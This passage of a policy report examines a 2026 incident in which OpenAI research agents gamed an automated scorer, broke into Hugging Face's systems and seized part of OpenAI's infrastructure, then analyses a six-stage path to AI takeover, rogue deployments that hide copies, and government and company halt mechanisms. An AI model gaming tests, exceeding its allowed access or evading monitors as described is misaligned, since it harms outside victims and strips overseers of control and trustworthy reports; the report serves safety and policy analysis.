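| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | It informs Hugging Face and tells the public the next day |

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the attack. They identified the message board on 27 June, but when the tests resumed ten days later, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Eight weeks passed between the staff's first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked another company.

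The public did not get a full account until 36 days after the first disclosure. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Five days later, Hugging Face published its own detailed report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complained that OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. OpenAI employees revealed more at a security conference on 5 August. The company's full report and the outside investigation came out on 26 August and corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. Even then, OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Platformer adds that nothing obliged the company to publish this much.

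### How much the investigators could see

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. They believe this covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

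OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, restricting it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. Those dates excluded the warning signs in May and the takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had been open about these limits and had never promised to search for root causes.

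OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

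Another problem was that many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators could count and cross-check the records. Their description of the agents' motives depends more on which excerpts the model chose.

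### Six stages

Cotra fears a process that starts with a rogue deployment, in which copies of an AI system run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for it. Her argument, as clarified on 30 August, goes from there to a takeover in roughly six stages. Nobody has yet had to reverse the later stages, so the remedies and costs in the table are inferred, partly from what OpenAI had to do in July.

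| Stage | What would still reverse it | Who would have to act | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment in an AI company | Stopping every unauthorised copy and rebuilding the affected computers | The company's security staff | Days or weeks of lost research |
| Weakened oversight | Inspecting the company's systems with people and tools the agents could not have influenced | The company's leaders, with outside help | Weeks or months of interrupted research |
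| Continued supply of computing power | Cutting off all computers the agents might be using | The company and the owners of its data centres | Lost revenue and a lost lead |
| Influence over successor models | Discarding the suspect models and retraining from an older one | The company, or a government if it refuses | Months of progress and perhaps the company's survival |
| Dependence of company and state | Replacing the systems with people or unrelated software | Governments, armed forces and major companies together | Disrupted services and weaker defences |
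| Seizure of hard power | Physical force, if people still control enough of it | Whoever still commands weapons and infrastructure | Possibly the losses of a major war |

The July agents had no rogue deployment during the week the investigators studied. OpenAI had launched them, each with its own task and budget, and they could not freely start more agents. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra says they would probably have done so if one of them had found an easy way. They were already putting considerable effort into general resources, such as better internet access, that might help the group later. Cotra expects agents at the leading companies to be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment by about the end of February 2027, unless security improves dramatically.

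OpenAI's clean-up shows that even this first stage takes work to reverse. The company removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, began rebuilding a whole group of servers and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July it found and stopped one more version, which was little used and which OpenAI had created itself. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding. Copies that a company had never launched would be harder to find. Material that agents leave behind can also be dangerous. The agents that gained administrator access on 19 July used a different unreleased model but got in with material from the earlier agents.

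To reach the second stage, agents would have to take an interest in the people watching them. In July they showed almost none, and the agents of 19 July acted so conspicuously that they set off an alarm. Cotra considers this the most reassuring part of the story but doubts that it will last. The same models can discuss people's motives well in a chat. The agents focused on an automated scorer because that was what they had read about, and Cotra thinks that if they had read about human reviewers instead, they might have tried as hard to deceive them. Nobody has tested this, and researchers currently can't test it on the model responsible because OpenAI has locked it away.

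If oversight fails, the company keeps supplying computing power without knowing what some of it is for. Cotra imagines between 100 and 10,000 rogue agents using a share too small to attract attention. Managers could shut everything down, but they would have to suspect something first, and suspicion is weak grounds for giving up revenue and a lead of a few months. The pressure to race therefore makes the third stage harder to reverse. The company would lose much less from a false alarm if its rivals would also pause while it investigated.

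The rogue agents could then recruit each new model after training, or influence the training itself so that the model favours them. The company can still return to an older model, but it has to know when the interference began. Otherwise it might start again from a compromised model, or go back much too far and throw away months of sound work. It would also have to examine any security software that the suspect models had written.

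The fifth stage needs no further action by the rogue agents. Companies and governments hand over more work to AI because it is useful, and the agents gain influence as the systems they have compromised take on more of that work. By then, shutting the systems down might mean running an army or a tax office without the software it relies on. A government would hesitate to shut down its systems if its rivals kept theirs. The emergency powers it might use would also depend on working computers and communications.

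Cotra is least specific about the last stage, in which agents seize hard power, the ability to coerce people physically. They would do this through control over military systems, drones and robots that governments had adopted because they could not compete without them. This depends on how far those technologies have spread, and the events of July provide no evidence about it.

### Why nobody might notice in time

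The point of no return could come well before the sixth stage, once the people who could still stop the process can no longer find out that they should. Early on, a company could end the danger within days, but it may have no sign that anything is wrong. By the time the signs are obvious, ending it may require several governments to act together at enormous cost.

More time does not necessarily help a company catch a rogue deployment. Suppose the company has a 20 percent chance of finding it in the first month. If that chance stays the same every month, the deployment has a 26 percent chance of surviving six months and a 7 percent chance of surviving a year. If newer models help it hide, so that the chance of discovery halves each month, it has a 65 percent chance of surviving either six months or a year, because almost all the opportunities to catch it come at the beginning. Cotra grants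 that slower progress gives people more chances to notice, but doubts that taking twice as long would be enough.

AI agents also make many innocent mistakes, so an employee who found a gap in the records or a strange result would probably blame ordinary sloppiness, as the investigators did when GPT-5.6 Sol made errors. The victim of the Hugging Face attack was outside OpenAI and had its own monitoring and reasons to go public. A deployment that stayed inside the company would have no such victim to raise the alarm. For this reason, Cotra thinks July may have been the clearest warning anyone will get.

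Something like this may already have happened. Outsiders have not examined the period after 13 July, and OpenAI says little about it. Platformer quotes Patel's view that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a hidden deployment or copied themselves out of the company during those days. Patel doubts that they did, because the consequences would be visible by now. That argument is reasonable for reckless agents like July's, but it would not apply to patient ones.

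### "More than 50% of the way"

To Cotra, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Earlier cases typically involved one agent altering a test to make it pass. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days on projects that none could have completed alone. Cotra thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception could motivate agents to maintain a rogue deployment.

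Her figure measures how far the agents' behaviour has moved, not the probability of a takeover. Even if agents were certain to reach the first of the six stages and had an 80 percent chance of getting from each stage to the next, the chance of a takeover would be 33 percent. Someone can therefore agree with Cotra about July and still think a takeover unlikely.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that they were trying to take power. This is the most important limit on what the incident shows. The incident is still worrying because they broke into two companies' systems to pass that test. Agents that need computers, information and freedom from interference to reach an ordinary goal have a reason to acquire them, even if they don't seek power for its own sake. How far they would go is unknown. Several of the July agents refused to risk their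 own results when the benefit to the group seemed small.

Others blame OpenAI. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the company disabled its own safeguards and that calling the models unstoppable advertises them. Klonick wants ordinary rules for a careless industry, such as mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering would have prevented the incident and that the models have no autonomy or intent.

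The missed warnings of May, June and July support much of this criticism. OpenAI itself says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But carelessness explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. Klonick also wrote four weeks before the investigators published their findings. Whether "intent" is the right word matters less than it seems. Patel replies that the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, whatever one calls the process that led to this.

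The two sides disagree more about whether better security would be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls concentrating on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents trying to get out will be much more capable in six months. She would rather change the training, above all by removing tasks that reward cheating. If that works, the behaviour seen in July could prove to be a fault of one generation of models. OpenAI reports that agents on a biology task also broke out when a tool they needed was missing, which suggests that whether a task is impossible matters more than whether it involves hacking.

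The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a calmer view, comparing the attack to the Morris worm of November 1988. A student's experimental program spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock led to the first computer emergency response team, and the foundation regards such accidents as inevitable and, if people can understand them, as a gift. The comparison partly supports Cotra, because the team started with four part-time workers and an international network took until about 2005 to build. It also assumes that people will be able to understand the next accident. The optimists have a point so far, since 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists further incidents with AI agents, none of which has caused significant damage.

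### The slow path

People could also lose control without any rogue deployment. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and media need people to create and consume what they publish. Votes and laws help too, but they are easier to ignore when the people behind them have no work or taxes to withhold. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, for example, are often less responsive to their citizens.

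If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses customers to one that does not, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-generated culture can make the change seem natural. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks, so solving alignment for individual systems would not prevent this outcome.

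This path begins at the fifth of the six stages. Early on, governments could reverse it by taxing automation, reserving some decisions for people or sharing ownership of AI widely. These measures would reduce growth, and a government that acted alone would also lose power relative to other states. No single step is obviously unacceptable, and every party can say that it would lose by turning back first. The slow path is thus a coordination failure even if no developer ever loses control of a system.

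The slow path is uncertain too, because people who own shares and elect governments might defend their position for a long time, and AI advisers that really served them could warn them about the danger. But the slow path also makes the sudden one easier, because a society that already delegates most decisions to AI gives a rogue deployment more to take over and is less likely to notice it.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

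In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They compare it to electricity, which transformed society but remained a tool. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They argue that a capable system does not automatically have power, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and trust a system with major roles only after it has worked well in minor ones. In their view, engineers can also limit what a system can do, monitor it and build in fail-safes without first solving alignment.

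This objection is strong against the last two stages, because armies and public authorities do not replace their systems every few months, and each delay gives people time to find faults. It is weaker against the first four, which take place inside companies that adopt their own newest models almost at once. In July, isolation and monitoring, on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely, failed at one of the world's leading developers. But they failed partly because staff did not act on alarms that worked, and companies in other industries have learned to fix that kind of fault.

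A system's success in minor roles is good evidence about how it would do in major ones only if it behaves the same way in both, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested might not. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that present systems are poor at keeping up such a deception, and the noisy agents of 19 July support that answer for now.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and then overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Much of this dispute is about the speed of self-improvement. Slow progress would give the habits of cautious institutions time to work, but if progress is fast, agents inside an AI company could influence several generations of successors before most of those institutions had finished testing the first.

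## How governments could stop a dangerous system in an emergency

Stopping an AI system in an emergency takes four steps. Someone has to notice the danger, someone with authority has to hear about it, someone has to order a halt, and people have to carry it out everywhere the system runs. If any step fails, the system keeps running. In late 2026 governments could take some of these steps within days, but they needed the developer's help with nearly all of them.

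| Step | Who could act in late 2026 | Under what power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developers, victims, government testers | Their own monitoring, and tests that developers agree to | Governments rely on developers to tell them about internal use |
| Tell | Developers, who report to California and the EU; Washington and Beijing, which can warn each other | California's SB 53, the EU AI Act, an agreement of September 2026 | Deadlines start only when the developer knows of an incident |
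| Order | US Commerce Department, European Commission | Export-control law, the EU AI Act | Both powers mainly concern who may get access to a model |
| Carry out | The developer and the cloud companies that host its model | Control of their own computers | Nobody has a reliable way to remove copies from everyone else's |

### Noticing the danger

Developers hold the records of what their systems do, so governments mostly see what developers show them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute test leading models, but companies provide those models voluntarily.

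California also requires information about models that a company uses only internally. *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Because the developer makes the assessment itself, the summary will leave out any danger the developer has missed.

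Victims can raise the alarm too, as Hugging Face did in July, and SB 53 requires the Office to accept reports from the public. But a victim may not know what has attacked it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later in the game, and they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. RAND's designers chose that delay, so it doesn't show how long identification would really take. In July, Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI told it, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

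### Telling the authorities

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
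- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

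Most of this list describes harm that has already happened. The July attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, so only the item on deception could have covered it. Even that is debatable, because the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, not the people monitoring them. A developer could plausibly have decided that it did not have to report the most serious warning of the year.

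The reporting rules do not give the Office the power to stop a model. It can choose to pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first consider trade secrets and national security. The public will see only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. A developer that breaks the law risks civil penalties from the state's attorney general, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

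The EU's rules cover more kinds of incident. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Companies that sign the code face less paperwork than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory must report within 2 days of learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or may reasonably be suspected of it. First reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and reportable incidents include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The signatory must then send updates until it resolves the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting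 under the EU AI Act* says these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before its release. The July attack fits the EU's description of a reportable incident much better than it fits SB 53's.

Both sets of deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay. A duty to report warning signs, such as agents reaching the internet when they should not be able to, would make the deadlines start earlier. It would also produce many more reports, most of them about harmless faults, and the Office would need staff who could identify the serious ones.

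### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A system that escapes in one country can do damage in another, whose government may mistake the damage for a deliberate attack. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed this on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. They also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that they would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits by November. The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using its new name for AI in general, while China's foreign ministry calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

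EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would justify an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. Without a threshold, officials who learn of an embarrassing failure at one of their own companies can persuade themselves that it is too small to mention. If the two sides have not agreed on a response, the government that receives a warning has to guess whether it is true. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

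US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had somewhat larger plans for the talks. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

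Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is less clear whether officials also held the separate dialogue planned for that month. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion for 23 November on how the dialogue and the channel were moving forward.

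Several analysts think regular contact matters more than the channel itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for regular talks before the first emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such forums last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Officials have little reason to believe a counterpart they have never spoken to who warns them that a runaway system is not a deliberate attack.

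The channel also needs somebody at each end who understands the models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single institution in either capital clearly has the job of evaluating models. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military or technical bodies have a stake in that work. Officials could still be passing a warning from office to office during the hours when acting on it would help most.

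### Ordering a halt

The main US policy on releasing AI models relies on developers' cooperation. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using classified tests of how well they can carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

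Even if every developer took part, the framework would miss much of the danger from misaligned systems. It measures what a model can do to other people's computers, not whether the model pursues goals of its own. It also applies shortly before a release, when a company may already have used the model internally for months.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could also act without a company's agreement. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 with strong safeguards for the public and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately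 check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The department could move this fast because it used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that officials normally send such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified that other agencies did not review the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).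 Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The legal basis may not be firm enough for the next emergency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that the department relied on in its letter. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that authority. By the end of June, a customer with employees in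 Canada was asking a court to throw out the order. If a court agrees that the department exceeded its powers, the government will lose its fastest way of stopping a model.

Article 93 of the AI Act, written for this purpose, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. This is a firmer legal basis than an export letter, but it concerns models on the European market, so the Commission would be largely unable to act against a model used only inside an American laboratory.

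### What the June withdrawal shows

Within three days of a model's release, a government learned of a possible danger and issued an order, and the company complied within hours. This is strong evidence that law and bureaucracy don't have to slow a halt. The order also seems to have changed how other companies behave. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has ways to limit a model's spread if they stay out of the voluntary framework.

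It is much less clear that the order was justified. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders have little to compare it with because the government has not published its own assessment. Anthropic regained access after training a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised officials earlier access to future models.

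A false alarm does harm beyond the lost revenue, because a company that thinks it lost 19 days to a misunderstanding may go to court next time or tell the government less. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Members of Congress from both parties criticised Commerce's approach at Kessler's hearing, and Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. A slower process would make fewer mistakes but might be useless in a real emergency. A law could provide some speed and some accuracy by allowing an immediate halt of a few days and requiring officials to justify any extension to an independent body.

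The June halt was also very easy to carry out. Anthropic knew where its models were running, and it could switch off access with the cloud companies that sold it. The models did nothing to stay in use. The order did not require Anthropic to stop running them, and its American employees could have kept using both. If the danger had been a misaligned system inside the company, a ban on foreign users would have left that system in place.

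OpenAI's experience in July is a better guide to a system that interferes with efforts to stop it. The company wanted to stop its agents and had full authority over its own computers, but it had to undo changes the agents had made to its servers, and at first it overlooked one version of the model. Those agents were not trying to survive. If a system hid copies of itself, a government could send the same letter on the same day and the company could obey it in full, but the copies the company did not know about would keep running.

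A company's refusal to comply would also be untested. The company could keep its model running while it fought the order in court, though it would risk prosecution. A letter from the US government also does not bind a developer in China, or the users of a model whose weights anyone can download. When Fable 5 went offline, anyone could still use Kimi K2.7 to find the vulnerabilities that had caused the alarm.

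### Carrying out a halt everywhere

If a dangerous system runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can cut its network connections or its power. If copies have spread to other organisations, each owner has to find and remove them. The US government can direct some of this work. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, but hospitals, banks and foreign governments do not have to follow them. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse in which companies and officials coordinate repairs to vulnerable software. These repairs keep new copies out but do not remove existing ones.

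*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and imminently threatens human welfare and the US government. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

| Option | What it would do | Collateral damage | Why it might fail |
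|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics and power grids on the ground | Loss of electricity and communications over huge areas, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield equipment, and nobody can predict the effect without trying it |
| Shutting down the internet | Stops copies from spreading and coordinating | Loss of services that societies depend on | The network has too many alternative routes, and existing copies survive |
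| Specialised AI tools | Programs compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or hunt it down and delete it | Possible loss of control over the tools themselves | The tools do not exist yet, and the rogue AI might beat them |

Vermeer estimates that a strong electromagnetic pulse across the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind. The attack could also hurt people more than the AI, because people would need electricity and communications to deal with whatever survived.

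Vermeer judges that a complete physical shutdown of the internet is impossible on any useful timescale. Disabling the busiest connections could slow a rogue AI, as could interfering with the systems that direct traffic or look up addresses. But those systems exist largely for people's convenience, and a capable AI might manage without them. Meanwhile, people would have to organise the removal of the AI's remaining copies without the internet.

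Vermeer rates AI tools for fighting a rogue AI as relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. A program that hunts another AI across the world's computers may need as much independence as its target, and the limits that keep it under human control could also make it lose. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

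Governments could also combine the options, using AI tools first, then restricting the internet to contain what remained, and using a pulse only as a last resort. Vermeer still concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing this situation is paramount. This conclusion follows partly from the study's design, which excluded local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and anything that requires lengthy cooperation between countries. Vermeer recognises that local measures are probably critical to any overall strategy. If governments agreed on a plan beforehand, they could respond together in many places at once and would have less need for a drastic measure with global effects.

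The timing of the earlier steps is therefore decisive. Until a system leaves its developer's computers, one company loses some revenue and research time if it is halted. Afterwards, a halt is far more disruptive, and the available tools may fail however much disruption governments accept.

### Response times and doubling times

A delay matters more when the system is improving faster. In the example of self-improvement with r = 2, the first doubling of software performance takes 91 days, the fifth takes 23 and the tenth takes 4.

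A future incident might unfold as slowly as July's, with 55 days between the first signs and the discovery of what happened. If the developer then used the full 15 days that California allows for a report, and the government took 3 days to order a halt, as it did in June, the order would come 73 days after the first signs. If those signs appeared at the start of the fifth doubling, the software would be more than 64 times as good by then, or only about a third better with r = 0.8. The company would spend three quarters of the 73 days finding out what happened, and the authorities would not hear of it until day 70. Better monitoring inside AI companies and earlier reports would therefore save far more time than faster orders.

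The table shows how many doublings would fit into each response time at the pace of the first, fifth and tenth doublings, with r = 2.

| Response | Days | First doubling (91 days) | Fifth (23 days) | Tenth (4 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California report, imminent danger to life | 1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.2 |
| EU report, critical infrastructure | 2 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 |
| US order after the release of Fable 5 | 3 | <0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
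| Ordinary California report, or longest EU deadline | 15 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| From the June order to restored access | 19 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Longest voluntary government access before release | 30 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| US–China channel, from agreement to 17 November, with no public alert threshold | 52 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| OpenAI, from first signs to link with the Hugging Face attack | 55 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 13.7 |
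| California summaries of risk from internal use | 91 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 22.6 |

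## What AI companies can agree among themselves

Governments depend on developers at almost every step of an emergency halt, so it matters how far developers will restrain themselves before anyone orders them to. A company can pause alone, promise to slow down if its rivals do, or adopt a standard with them and let outsiders check that everyone follows it.

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, it does worse against a racing rival than if it had raced too. Pausing alone therefore makes sense mainly when the company loses little by it, when it brings another benefit, such as a more reliable product, or when it might persuade rivals to follow.

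A promise to hold back only if rivals do too removes a company's fear of holding back alone, but it requires common knowledge that all of them are willing. Suppose each of five companies would hold back if it were at least 50 percent sure that all four rivals would. If each company thinks every rival is 80 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others, it puts the chance that all four do at 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. That is below the threshold, so all five race even though all were willing to hold back. At 90 percent per rival, the chance is 66 percent and all five hold back. Private reassurance may not be enough, because a company that has learned in confidence that its rivals are willing still has to consider whether they know that it is willing too. If they doubt that, they will race.

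With a shared standard, companies no longer have to guess at each other's intentions, but they still need to know whether the others comply. Much of what a standard on the pace of development would cover is internal to each company, such as which model its researchers are using and whether it has started a large training run, so an independent party needs access to check.

### Pausing alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This is unsurprising given the models of racing. While the danger is remote, a company gives up little by promising to pause regardless of what its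 rivals do. It gives up the most when capabilities are advancing quickly and competitors are close, which is also when the promise would have mattered.

Companies have still held back in particular cases. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

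OpenAI showed real restraint by giving up a planned product in a close race. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel it. The company's loss was also limited, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Cancelling a release also does not by itself prevent a company from using the model internally. The day after the Reuters report, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

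Anthropic went further on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists the steps that Amodei announced:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this.
- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it at once.
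- Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.
- Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more were moving.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them as it dropped its earlier commitments. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, but one morning's price is weak evidence about what restraint costs.

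### Why six weeks buys two or three days

Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the actual effect is larger, but not by much.

The figure is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff still have their current models, chips and smaller experiments, so the run that starts in January will use methods six weeks more advanced. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. As a rough illustration, if the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one, 42 days without it would set research back by about 2.5 days.

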